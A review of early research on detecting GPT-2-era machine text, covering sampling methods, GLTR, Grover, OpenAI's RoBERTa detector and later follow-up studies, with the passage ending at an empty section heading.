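# Early research on detecting GPT-2-era text: Grover, GLTR and the effect of sampling

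## How GPT-2-era text was generated and how detection was measured

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, is a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Given an opening sentence, it could continue for several paragraphs in fluent English, with errors that a quick reader would often miss. OpenAI held back the full version for nine months, and in that time several research groups tested whether software or attentive readers could tell such text from human writing. Their results varied a good deal, and much of the difference came from how the program picked each word and what the researchers counted as success.

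### The staged release

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists the uses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing, and faked or abusive posts on social media. OpenAI had trained four versions of GPT-2 with different numbers of parameters (the values set during training). It published the smallest immediately and the others in stages.

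| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Count in early papers | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 117 million | Announcement and technical paper |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | Samples from all four models, human texts for comparison, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 762 million | First version of a report on the release |
| November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and the updated report |

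OpenAI later corrected its original parameter counts for GPT-2, but the old counts still appear in file names and papers, so "GPT-2 117M" and "GPT-2 124M" refer to the same model.

Detection mattered to this release schedule because most of the harms on OpenAI's list depend on readers mistaking machine text for human writing. If platforms can easily identify such text, a public model does less damage. In May, OpenAI wrote that it hoped research on bias, detection and misuse would give it the confidence to publish the larger models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the whole process, treats detectability by people and machines as a key factor in how the model affects society.

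Five studies from 2019 make up most of this history. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released Grover, a news-writing model with its own detector, in May. Anton Bakhtin, Sam Gross and colleagues at Facebook AI Research published a study of trained detectors in June. GLTR, a tool that shows readers how predictable each word of a text is, appeared in July. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) compared human and machine judges in November. OpenAI published the results of its strongest detector the same month, together with the last GPT-2 model.

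### From probabilities to text

GPT-2 processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). At each step, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the text so far. Nearly all the probability may be on "door" after "She unlocked the front", but it is spread over hundreds of nouns after "Yesterday I bought a".

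Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole text:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, x₂ the second, and the bar means "given". Anyone with the model can compute this number for any text, whoever wrote it, and a family of detectors depends on that.

The model only computes probabilities for the next token. A separate rule, the sampling method (many papers say "decoding strategy"), picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The same model produces very different prose with different sampling methods, so "generator" here means the model together with its sampling method.

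Searching for the most probable continuation works badly for open-ended writing. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes and used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and favours the one with the highest total probability. The output was soon repeating the name of a Mexican university over and over. They found that each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable, which sustains the loop.

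Generators draw each token at random, in proportion to a set of probabilities. Untruncated sampling uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Papers also call it pure, random or ancestral sampling, or label it "temperature 1" or "p = 1.0". The other methods change the probabilities before the draw.

Temperature, written T, sharpens or flattens the whole distribution. In the form that Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, use, each probability is raised to the power 1/T, and the results are then scaled so that they add up to 1:

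P′(x) = P(x)^(1/T) ÷ (the sum of P(y)^(1/T) over all tokens y)

Setting the temperature T below 1 makes already probable tokens more likely to be chosen, and setting it above 1 makes rare tokens more likely. As T approaches 0, sampling approaches always choosing the most probable token. Many papers describe the same operation as dividing the model's raw scores by T before converting them to probabilities.

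Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and discards the rest. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale what is left:

P′(x) = P(x) ÷ S if x is in the kept set, and 0 otherwise

where S is the total probability of the kept set.

Suppose the vocabulary had only five tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05.

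| Token | Untruncated | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.8 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.714 | 0.588 | 0.769 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.286 | 0.235 | 0.123 |
| C | 0.15 | 0 | 0.176 | 0.069 |
| D | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.031 |
| E | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.008 |

Top-k sampling with k = 2 keeps tokens A and B and divides each probability by their total, 0.7. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.8 also keeps C, because A and B total less than 0.8, and this raises the kept total to 0.85. At temperature 0.5 the exponent is 2, so each of the five probabilities is squared and then divided by the sum of the squares, 0.325. Temperature doesn't remove any tokens, but it lowers the chance of E from 1 in 20 to 1 in 130.

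### Why generators cut off rare tokens

With a real vocabulary, the bottom of the table is tens of thousands of rows long. Each of those tokens is very improbable, but their combined probability can be noticeable. For example, 40,000 tokens with an average probability of one in four million have a combined probability of 1%. At that rate, about 87% of 200-token passages will contain at least one of them.

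A language model predicts each token from the text before it, so one bad token can spoil more than its own sentence. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018), an early paper on machine-written stories, sampled only from the ten most probable words for this reason. The model's training text did not contain such mistakes, so the text it generates after them is worse. Holtzman and colleagues saw this when they continued the unicorn story with untruncated sampling. The animals became "Bolivian Cavalleros", and a professor's quoted remarks drifted to lunch and television reporters.

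They blamed an "unreliable tail", meaning that the model assigns too much total probability to rare tokens. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later gave a theoretical explanation in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. A model's errors can leave some probability on tokens that could not actually occur at that point in the text. They proved that discarding every token below some probability threshold can guarantee that only tokens that could occur are sampled.

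A fixed cutoff k works in some contexts and fails in others. A small k excludes hundreds of reasonable nouns after "Yesterday I bought a", which makes the prose bland, but a large k allows dozens of tokens that make no sense after "She unlocked the front", and rescaling makes them more likely. The nucleus, by contrast, changes size with the distribution, usually between one token and about a thousand. Top-k was still the familiar choice in 2019, and Radford and colleagues used k = 40 for the sample texts in the GPT-2 paper.

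Truncation also changes the statistics of the text. Holtzman and colleagues had the 774-million-parameter model continue the openings of 5,000 web documents, for up to 200 tokens each, and compared the probability of the results under the model with that of human text. Top-k text was more probable than human text, because people choose surprising words more often than top-k sampling does. Untruncated text was less probable than human text. Adjusting p could bring nucleus text close to the human level, though matching this one average does not rule out other differences. Truncation can therefore remove nonsense that readers would notice while introducing a difference that a machine can measure, and Ippolito and colleagues built their study around that conflict.

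### How researchers scored detectors

A detector takes a text and labels it human-written or machine-written. Usually it computes a score first and labels the text machine-written when the score passes a cut-off.

Zero-shot detection scores a text directly from a language model's probabilities, without training on labelled examples. The simplest version, which Solaiman and colleagues tried, compares the total probability of the text under GPT-2 with a threshold, though setting the threshold well requires some texts of known origin. GLTR shows the same kind of information to a human reader. A trained classifier instead learns from many examples labelled human or machine. It can be as simple as a formula over word counts or as large as a second language model adapted to the task. The Grover detectors, the best systems from Bakhtin and colleagues, and OpenAI's final detector are all adapted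 language models.

Both approaches need texts whose origin is known, and OpenAI's May release provided them. For each of the four models, OpenAI published 250,000 untruncated samples and 250,000 top-k samples with k = 40, two million in all, plus smaller sets for validation and testing. Half of the samples came from the two largest models, which the public could not yet run. The listed files include no nucleus samples, so researchers studying nucleus sampling had to generate their own.

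For the human examples, OpenAI added 250,000 documents from WebText, the collection it had used to train GPT-2. OpenAI had kept these particular documents out of training. Radford and colleagues had built WebText from about eight million web pages, found through Reddit links that had earned at least three "karma", or roughly three net upvotes. The test is stricter when the human and machine texts are of the same kind. If the machine texts imitate web pages and the human texts are children's books, a detector can score well just by telling the two genres apart. For this reason, Ippolito and colleagues also took their human examples from WebText.

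Accuracy is the share of texts that a detector labels correctly. OpenAI and Ippolito and colleagues both measured it on sets that were half human and half machine text, where guessing scores 50%. Accuracy depends on the cut-off score used to separate human from machine text, but the AUC ("area under the curve") does not. The AUC is the chance that a random machine text gets a more machine-like score than a random human text, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. One of Ippolito and colleagues' classifiers reached an AUC of 0.99 but an accuracy of only 88%, because it ordered the texts almost perfectly but used the wrong cut-off. Dubois and colleagues report that changes in the sampling settings reduced a detector's AUC from 0.99 to 0.01, which means that it then gave the human text the more machine-like score in nearly every pair.

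A platform or a teacher can't tell from either number how far to trust a flag, because machine-written texts may be rare outside the laboratory. A detector that misclassifies 5% of human texts and 5% of machine texts is 95% accurate on a balanced test. If it checks 10,000 texts, of which 100 (1%) are machine-written, it correctly flags 95 of those but wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 human texts. Only about 16% of the 590 flagged texts are machine-written.

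The split between the two kinds of error matters a great deal here. A detector that wrongly flags only 0.1% of human texts but misses 9.9% of machine texts also has 95% accuracy on a balanced test. On the same 10,000 texts, it would flag about 100, of which about 90 would be machine-written. Study summaries often report only accuracy, which is the same for both detectors.

In its six-month follow-up of August 2019, OpenAI wrote that a working system would need very few false positives and probably an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%, while its research suggested that existing methods reached the low to mid 90s. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of human text and missed 0.1% of generated text, about 91% of its flags in the example above would be right. By November, OpenAI's best detector was about 95% accurate on text from the largest model. OpenAI judged this too low for use without human judgment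 and metadata (information about an account and its activity). It published the detector anyway, knowing that forgers could use it to test their own text.

OpenAI released the largest model too. It had found no strong evidence of misuse, and in a survey by its partners at Cornell University, readers rated the model's text only slightly more credible than text from the version already public (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10). OpenAI had delayed the release partly in the hope of better detection, but it released the model without a detector that met its standard.

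## Detecting text from the probabilities of its words: GLTR

GLTR (Giant Language model Test Room, pronounced "glitter") is a tool meant to help readers judge whether a human or a machine wrote a text. It colours each word according to how predictable the word is to a language model, but does not classify the text itself. Researchers at Harvard and IBM released it a few months before OpenAI published a detector that still needed human judgment.

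Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) assumed in *GLTR* that most systems produce fluent text by choosing mainly words the model ranks as highly probable, whether through top-k sampling, a low temperature or beam search. People don't choose words this way, so their writing should contain more words that a model ranks low.

### How the tool works

GLTR runs a text through a scoring model, which need not be the model that wrote it. At each position it records three things:

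- the probability of the word that actually appears
- the rank of that word among all the candidates
- the entropy of the distribution, −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w), which is low when one candidate dominates and high when many are plausible

In the five-token distribution from the sampling example (0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05), token C has a probability of 0.15 and a rank of 3, and the distribution's entropy is 1.92 bits. If A had a probability of 0.96 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy would be only 0.32 bits, and C would be a much more surprising continuation. Gehrmann and colleagues expected machine text to have high-probability, top-ranked tokens and low entropy, because a model should assign most of the probability to a few tokens when the preceding text resembles its own output.

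GLTR's default view colours each word by its rank, using green for the 10 most probable candidates, yellow for the rest of the top 100, red for the rest of the top 1,000 and purple for anything lower. Another view shows each word's probability relative to the top candidate's, and histograms summarise all three measurements.

The public version offered two scoring models. GPT-2 117M, the smallest GPT-2, predicts each word from the text before it. BERT, a Google model trained to fill in blanks, predicts each word from up to 30 words on either side. Gehrmann and colleagues used the small GPT-2 to score a continuation of the unicorn story written by the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. None of the continuation was purple and very little was red. A New York Times article and a scientific abstract had far more purple and red words.

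### Validation on six sources

To test the measurements without human readers, Gehrmann and colleagues fitted simple classifiers to 300 articles, 50 from each of six sources. The three machine sources were the largest GPT-2 model sampled at temperature 0.7, the same model sampled with top-k 40, and Heliograf, the Washington Post's automated system for reporting local sports and governors' races. The human texts came from children's books, the New York Times, and abstracts in *Nature* and *Science*. The researchers trained each classifier on four sources and tested it on the remaining two, one human and one machine.

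| What the classifier used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Word counts ("bag of words") | 0.63 ± 0.11 |
| Average probability under GPT-2 | 0.71 ± 0.25 |
| Average probability under BERT | 0.70 ± 0.27 |
| Four rank bands under GPT-2 | 0.87 ± 0.07 |
| Four rank bands under BERT | 0.85 ± 0.09 |

The rank bands did best with either scoring model. Under GPT-2, words outside the top 100 appeared 2.41 times as often in human texts as in machine texts. Average probability was far less consistent, probably because it also depends on genre, since a children's book is easier to predict than a scientific abstract, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Gehrmann and colleagues plotted entropy but did not test it as a classifier. They found that people use low-ranked words even where the model gives nearly all the probability to something else.

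Each test involved only 100 articles. Both GPT-2 sources used sampling methods that fit GLTR's assumption, so the validation doesn't measure how well GLTR works when a generator picks unlikely words more often. The comparison with word counts also favors GLTR, because 200 articles are too few to train a word-count classifier well. With hundreds of thousands of training examples, Ippolito and colleagues got an AUC of 0.87 from word counts on top-k text, the same as GLTR's best figure in its own tests.

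### The student study

The better-known result comes from a test of 35 students in a university course on language processing. Gehrmann and colleagues asked them to pick out the real texts in two rounds of five, with a 90-second limit. Each round contained two New York Times texts, two GPT-2 texts at temperature 0.7 and one Heliograf text. The students saw plain text in the first round, then had a short tutorial and saw the second round with the colours showing. Accuracy rose from 54.2% in the first round to 72.3% in the second.

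Gehrmann and colleagues describe 54.2% as barely above chance. But three in every five texts were machine-written, so a student who answered "fake" every time would have scored 60%. The students fell short of that because they were too trusting. They accepted 56% of the texts as real when only 40% were, including 68.6% of the Heliograf texts and 51.4% of the GPT-2 texts. (These rates do not fit the published accuracy. They imply that students accepted about 54% of the real articles, which would put overall accuracy near 47%.)

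The 72.3% is better evidence. Students who were only guessing couldn't be expected to beat 60% on this mix of texts, however often they guessed "fake", so they were telling the texts apart. It is less clear how much the colours helped, because the coloured round always came after the tutorial and five texts of practice, and no group had the tutorial without the colours. Gehrmann and colleagues assigned texts to rounds at random, which guards against the second set being easier but not against the students learning. Some of what the students noticed also had little to do with rank, such as GPT-2 repeating the name Pérez where a person would have written "he", and Heliograf reusing the same sentence structures.

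The sampling temperature of 0.7 also made generated text easier to spot with the overlay. At that temperature, a candidate that was 100 times less probable than the top one becomes about 720 times less probable, so red and purple words nearly vanish. The study supports only the conclusion that a short lesson and the colours helped students of the subject spot text from generators that mostly choose high-probability words.

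### Why other probability scores did worse

Other groups tried similar scores in 2019 without a human reader, and their results ranged from useful to worthless.

Solaiman and colleagues report that OpenAI's threshold on total probability was 83–85% accurate on top-k 40 text, using the largest GPT-2 to compute the probabilities. Accuracy fell to 76% when they trained the generator further on Amazon reviews but kept the original model for scoring. OpenAI's simple classifier based on counts of words and word pairs was more accurate, reaching 93% on top-k text from the largest model.

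Bakhtin, Gross and colleagues (2019), in *Real or Fake?*, got only 50.5–57.1% from a log-likelihood score (the logarithm of the text's probability). Their generators used top-k sampling with k = 10, which ought to make detection easier, but the task was much harder because a person had written 120 or 140 of the 160 tokens in each fake passage. The score covered the whole passage, so differences between the human-written contexts could easily outweigh the effect of the machine-written part.

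An earlier version of the paper supports this explanation. In it, Bakhtin and colleagues used the same kind of score to pick the human passage out of eleven that shared a context. Choosing the least probable passage was right 53–68% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. Human and machine passages with the same context therefore tended to differ in score, but a single threshold for all passages couldn't pick up the difference.

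Ippolito and colleagues had the least success with GLTR's method. They scored text with the same 774-million-parameter GPT-2 that had generated it and sorted the word ranks into four bins (1, 2–5, 6–100 and above 100), which differ slightly from GLTR's colour bands.

| Study | Score | Machine text | Human text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gehrmann and colleagues | Rank bands | Temperature 0.7, top-k 40, Heliograf | Children's books, news, abstracts | AUC 0.87 |
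| Solaiman and colleagues | Total probability | Top-k 40 | WebText | 83–85% accuracy |
| Bakhtin and colleagues | Log-likelihood | Top-k 10, 20 or 40 tokens of 160 | Books, news, Wikipedia | 50.5–57.1% accuracy |
| Ippolito and colleagues | Total probability | Top-k 40, nucleus 0.96, untruncated | WebText | 61–65% accuracy |
| Ippolito and colleagues | Rank bins | Same as above | WebText | AUC 0.52–0.56 |

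Ippolito and colleagues attribute the gap between their scores of 0.52–0.56 and GLTR's 0.87 to the choice of human texts. Their human texts came from WebText, while GLTR's came from genres that the machine texts did not match.

This explanation is reasonable for untruncated text. Such text is sampled directly from the model's probabilities, so it differs from human writing of the kind the model was trained on only because of the model's errors. The model assigns lower probabilities to human writing unlike its training data, which makes that writing easier to tell apart from generated text.

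It is a poor explanation for top-k text, where the AUC was lowest, at 0.52. If a generator draws only from its top 40 candidates, and the same model then scores the text in the same context, no token can rank outside the top 40, so the bin for ranks above 100 must be empty. Human text regularly has tokens in that bin. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) found that on average 5.6% of human-chosen tokens in fiction, news and Wikipedia ranked outside the top 100 under five open models. That is about ten tokens in one of Ippolito and colleagues' 192-token excerpts. Writing closer to GPT-2's training text might have fewer, but even a rate of 2% would leave about four. Checking whether the last bin is empty should therefore separate nearly all the human texts from the top-k texts.

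The 0.52 is even more surprising because they got an AUC of 0.76 on the same top-k text using 50 bins, each 1,000 ranks wide. With those bins, all the machine tokens should fall in the top bin, so only human tokens outside the top 1,000 can distinguish the two kinds of text. Those tokens are also outside the top 100, so the four-bin version had the same evidence and more. Genre can't explain the difference, because the texts were identical. A mismatch between the contexts used for writing and scoring, or a fault in computing the ranks or fitting the classifier, seems more likely, but the published results don't show which.

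Genre also doesn't explain why total probability gave 61% accuracy on top-k 40 text here and 83–85% at OpenAI, since both used WebText. Ippolito and colleagues used short excerpts, which are harder to classify. They also set the cut-off by comparing each text with the average human and average machine text, which may not be the most accurate choice.

### What happened when others repeated the test

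Bahri, Metzler and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality*, rebuilt GLTR's classifier at Google as part of a study of low-quality web pages. They kept the original four bands, used the largest GPT-2 for scoring and took their human texts from WebText. The machine texts came from all four GPT-2 models, half sampled without truncation and half with top-k. The classifier was 75% accurate, well above what an AUC near 0.52 would suggest. A classifier that misclassified only the untruncated texts would also score 75% on this mix, but Bahri and colleagues give only the combined figure. The same classifier scored 80% on Grover articles, all generated with top-k or nucleus sampling.

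Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compared the individual measurements on a fairer set of texts. They gave the largest GPT-2 the first 30 tokens of human news stories, Wikipedia paragraphs and short stories, and compared its continuations with the originals, so that genre and subject were roughly the same on both sides. On text sampled with top-k 40, the AUC was 0.89–0.97 for average log-probability and 0.79–0.87 for average rank. Taking the logarithm of each rank before averaging raised the AUC for rank to 0.92–0.98, because a single token with a rank of 20,000 no longer dominates the average. *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (2026) still uses log-rank as a baseline.

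Entropy, the remaining GLTR measurement, did badly. Mitchell and colleagues treated high entropy as a sign of machine text, the reverse of GLTR's expectation, because that worked more often in their data. On top-k GPT-2 text, this gave scores of 0.58 for news, 0.55 for Wikipedia and 0.35 for stories. Only the stories result, which was below 0.5, matched GLTR's expectation.

Their own method, DetectGPT, uses the same probabilities differently. It rewords small parts of a passage many times and checks whether the probability drops. Rewording tends to make machine text less probable, but it can make human text either more or less probable. DetectGPT reached 0.99 on all three kinds of GPT-2 text, but it required scoring up to 100 altered copies of each passage.

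### How often people choose words that a generator can't

GLTR's assumption is about machines, but it can be tested from the human side. Garcés Arias and colleagues took human texts and counted how often the writer's next token fell outside the set that a sampling method would have kept:

exclusion rate = (human tokens outside the kept set) ÷ (all human tokens)

Top-k sampling excluded 18.1% of human word choices at k = 10 and 8.1% at k = 50. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 excluded 8.0%. About three-quarters of human choices are among the model's top five candidates, and the less predictable ones are disproportionately content words. In a separate analysis of three smaller GPT-2 models at k = 10, the exclusion rate was 42.4% for content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 12.0% for function words, such as "the" and "of".

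They then generated 1.86 million texts with six open models and trained classifiers on two features, the text's average log-probability under a separate model and the variety of its short word sequences. The mean AUC was about 0.97. A classifier trained only on text from the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, did almost as well on five newer models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2 from 2024, as classifiers trained on each model's own text (an average of 0.949 against 0.950).

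The averages need careful interpretation because 35 of the 59 sampling settings were variants of contrastive search, which penalises candidates too similar to the preceding text, and six were beam search, whose output is very easy to detect. The software's default settings may also have added truncation beyond what the researchers specified. All the texts were in English and at most 256 tokens long, and no tested model is newer than 2024, so the results do not show that text from current models is as easy to detect.

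The link between excluded words and detection is also weaker than it appears from the headline figures. Garcés Arias and colleagues tried sampling methods that exclude fewer human choices by keeping tokens above a probability floor. On Qwen 2 this lowered the AUC by up to 0.16, as they had predicted, but on GPT-2 XL some of these methods made the text easier to detect. Contrastive search with k = 3 excludes more than a quarter of human choices, yet in one case a classifier using the two features scored only 0.54. GLTR's rank bands would probably still expose that text if the generator were the scoring model, because every token would be green.

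Sampling at temperature 1 produced some of the other low scores, with AUCs of 0.53 for Falcon 2 and 0.62 for GPT-2 XL on news. Gehrmann and colleagues foresaw that a forger could defeat their overlay by sampling improbable words more often. They expected this to make the text less coherent, and so less likely to fool a reader.

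## Trained classifiers and the claim that a generator is its own best detector

GLTR measures a feature its designers chose in advance, the predictability of words, whereas a trained classifier can use any difference between the human and machine texts it was trained on. Such classifiers were the most accurate detectors of 2019, but researchers disagreed about which language model to build them from. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", the paper that introduced Grover, concluded that the best choice was the generator itself, and argued on that basis for publishing powerful generators. OpenAI's results six months later partly contradicted that conclusion.

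### How Grover writes and detects news

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, built Grover to study an attacker who wants fake news on a chosen subject. GPT-2 offers little control beyond the opening words. Grover also accepts an article's metadata (website, date, authors and headline) and can generate any of these fields, or the article itself, from the others. An attacker could supply a headline linking vaccines to autism and the name of a newspaper's website, use Grover to write the story, and then use it again to add a fake byline and a more convincing headline.

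Grover has the same architecture as GPT-2 and comes in three sizes: Base (124 million parameters), Large (355 million) and Mega (1.5 billion). All three were trained on RealNews, a 120-gigabyte collection of articles from 5,000 news sites.

To turn Grover into a classifier, the researchers put a special token at the end of each article and fed the model's internal state there into one additional layer, which outputs "human" or "machine". They trained it on 5,000 human articles from April 2019 and 5,000 generated by Grover from real metadata, then tested it on 8,000 more. In the unpaired test, the classifier labels each article separately. In the paired test, it compares a human and a machine article with the same metadata and picks the more machine-like one. The paired test is easier, but a platform would rarely have the matching human article, so the unpaired results are more relevant.

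| Detector | Parameters | Unpaired accuracy on Grover-Mega's news |
|---|---|---|
| Grover-Mega | 1.5 billion | 91.6% |
| Grover-Large | 355 million | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% |
| BERT-Large | 340 million | 68.0% |

Each figure is for the sampling setting that the detector handled worst in validation.

The paper's abstract compares 92% for Grover with 73% for the best existing detectors, but no other detector in the unpaired table reaches 73%. The number probably comes from an earlier version of the paper. *Neural Deepfake Detection with Factual Structure of Text* (Zhong et al., 2020) reproduces a set of Grover's results in which BERT-Large scores 73.1%.

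A bigger problem is that the detector that scored 92% has more than four times as many parameters as any of its rivals. OpenAI had not yet published a GPT-2 of that size. At equal size, Grover's lead over GPT-2 is 9.4 points. Moving from Grover-Large to Grover-Mega adds another 12.1 points, and size may not be the only reason. The Mega detector started from a copy of the generator saved after 700,000 of its 800,000 training steps. Zellers and colleagues used this earlier copy to reduce the overlap between the two, but a defender's detector would share even this much with the attacker's generator only if the attacker used a published model.

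The other Grover results also don't quite fit the claim that a generator is its own best detector, because the best detector for text from the smaller Grovers was a bigger Grover. A Grover detector was roughly 90% accurate on text from a Grover generator of its own size, but more than 98% accurate on text from a smaller one.

### Why Grover did better than GPT-2 and BERT

Zellers and colleagues attribute Grover's lead to how the generator chose its tokens. Nucleus sampling never picks a token from the discarded tail of the distribution, but people sometimes use those tokens. If each human token has probability p of falling inside the nucleus, all n tokens of a text fall inside it with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.96 and 100 tokens, that is less than 2%. The boundary of the nucleus depends on the generator's probabilities, so a detector with different probabilities is less able to locate the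 missing tail.

"Defending Against Neural Fake News" also suggests that these traces may be most visible to a model that processes text from left to right, as Grover does and BERT does not. The paper's table gives this little support, because GPT-2 also works from left to right but beat BERT by only 2.1 points, and it was 3 points behind in the earlier figures.

Grover-Large differs from the GPT-2 of the same size mainly in its training data, which was RealNews instead of WebText. Zellers and colleagues gave BERT extra training on RealNews, but only for 50,000 steps of 256 sequences each. The Grover-Mega detector was trained for 700,000 steps of 512, or about 28 times as many sequences. Longer training on news explains the results at equal size better than the direction in which a model processes text.

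### The argument for releasing generators

A defender may not have 5,000 examples from a particular attacker, so Zellers and colleagues tested a classifier trained with only 16 to 256 articles from Grover-Mega. With these alone, its accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. When the researchers filled the rest of the training set with articles from the smaller Grover-Large, accuracy rose to around 78%. It approached the original 92% as the share of Grover-Mega articles grew.

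The researchers used these results to support publishing generators. They argued that if developers keep generators private, defenders lose the best detectors and a supply of training text, while a determined attacker can build a generator anyway. They put the cost of Grover-Mega at about $25,000 for training and $10,000 for data collection. They planned to publish the two smaller models and give the largest to researchers who applied for it. They also proposed that platforms scan news articles on upload, as YouTube scans videos, with people checking the results.

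### OpenAI's result with RoBERTa

OpenAI built its November 2019 detector from RoBERTa, a version of BERT that Facebook trained on more data with a better procedure. RoBERTa, like BERT, is poorly suited to writing text, but Solaiman and colleagues found that it detected text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy and consistently beat a GPT-2 detector of equal size. They called this "in part contrary" to Grover's findings. They don't give the GPT-2 detectors' scores, so the size of RoBERTa's lead is unknown.

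OpenAI's comparison contradicts the idea that a detector should resemble the generator, but it does not test Grover's 91.6% result, in which the detector was nearly the same model as the generator. RoBERTa's larger version has 356 million parameters, and a GPT-2 of equal size is a smaller version of the 1.5-billion-parameter generator.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of BERT as Grover's rival. Zhong and colleagues trained the smaller version of RoBERTa on 10,000 Grover-style articles, the same number Zellers and colleagues used. It scored 80.7%, compared with 67.2% for BERT and 70.1% for Grover-Base, at about the same size. It also matched Grover-Large, which is nearly three times bigger. The sampling settings may have differed slightly between the two papers, but that is unlikely to account for a ten-point lead over Grover-Base.

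The number of examples also matters. When Zhong and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on 500,000 web texts, half of them from GPT-2, BERT reached 85.1% and RoBERTa 90.1%. RoBERTa's lead over the small BERT shrank from 13.5 points to 5. A model that starts with suitable knowledge seems to need fewer examples, and OpenAI had far more examples than Grover's team used. But the subject matter also changed from news to general web pages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of examples.

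Shared training data is harder to rule out. RoBERTa's training data included news and a public imitation of WebText, which covered the kinds of human writing used in both tests. Training on similar human writing may help detection as much as training on the generator's output does, but none of these experiments separates the two effects.

Solaiman and colleagues agreed that publishing generators has benefits for defence, but replied that it also enables misuse and that "defenses are not impenetrable". For example, when their partners at the Middlebury Institute, who study extremism, fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing, Grover missed most of the output. Grover flagged a small share of it while almost never mislabelling human text, which could still be enough to expose a network that posts a great deal.

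The RoBERTa result weakens the argument for release in another way, because a defender can use a model that is little help to a forger. The defender still needs samples from the generator, preferably from the largest version. In OpenAI's tests with nucleus sampling, a detector trained on text from the smallest GPT-2 was only 79.3% accurate on the largest model's text. A detector trained on the largest model's text was 96.0% accurate on text from the same model and 96.9% accurate on text from the smallest. But a company can publish samples without publishing the model, as OpenAI had done in May.

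### Later tests of the claim

Pu, Sarwar and colleagues (2022), in *Deepfake Text Detection*, made the comparison that OpenAI had left out. They tested the published Grover-Mega detector against RoBERTa, which has less than a tenth as many parameters and was trained on the same number of articles. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of machine texts it finds.

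| News source | Grover-Mega, F1 | RoBERTa, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grover | 87.1 | 86.3 |
| AI-Writer | 87.6 | 92.1 |
| ArticleForge | 76.9 | 87.4 |

The researchers bought articles from two commercial writing services, AI-Writer and ArticleForge, in 2020 and 2021. Grover kept a lead of less than one point on its own text and clearly lost to the other detector on text from generators that neither had seen. By then, the original claim was hard to defend for trained classifiers, at least as practical advice.

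Later research has not settled whether bidirectional models make better detectors than left-to-right ones. *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025), a study of Chinese text, cites evidence that newer left-to-right models, when adapted for detection, can match or surpass bidirectional models such as BERT and RoBERTa.

Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023) studied probability-based detection in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*. They used 23 models to detect text from 15 generators with DetectGPT's test, which checks whether small rewordings make a passage less probable. A generator usually had some advantage on its own text. On text from Facebook's OPT-6.7B, the generator itself reached an AUC of 0.91, smaller models in the same family reached 0.87–0.89, and a GPT-2 with about 125 million parameters reached 0.84.

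Self-detection had only a small advantage, and it can't be used when the generator is unknown or private. The smallest OPT model, with 125 million parameters, came within 0.07 of self-detection on average. On ChatGPT's text it scored 0.81, while OPT-6.7B scored 0.58. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that large models also assign high probabilities to human writing and respond less strongly to text from generators smaller than themselves, while small models separate human and generated text more widely. The generators in this study date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are not a guide to current models.

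More recent studies ask a chatbot-style model who wrote a text. *I know myself better, but not really greatly* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models this way and reported that each detects its own text best. Five of the six had their highest score on their own text, but the scores were poor, with F1 between 59 and 71.

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, repeated the experiment with 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the same 1,000 human texts. None of the 15 did best on its own text. Compared with their results on other models of the same generation, four were significantly better on their own text and three were significantly worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best detector overall, with an average accuracy of 99.2%, but it was least accurate on its own text, at 94.2%. Five of the six researchers had also worked on the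 earlier study, and they now think its pattern was probably accidental or due to errors.

The detector's age mattered much more. The eight models from 2026 averaged 91.5% accuracy on one another's text and their own, without any training as detectors. The texts came from straightforward prompts that didn't try to evade detection, and the human examples came from a public dataset that may have been in the newer models' training data. Even so, Yuan and colleagues ran the broadest direct test of the claim so far and found no general advantage for self-detection.

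### What happens when the generator or the subject changes

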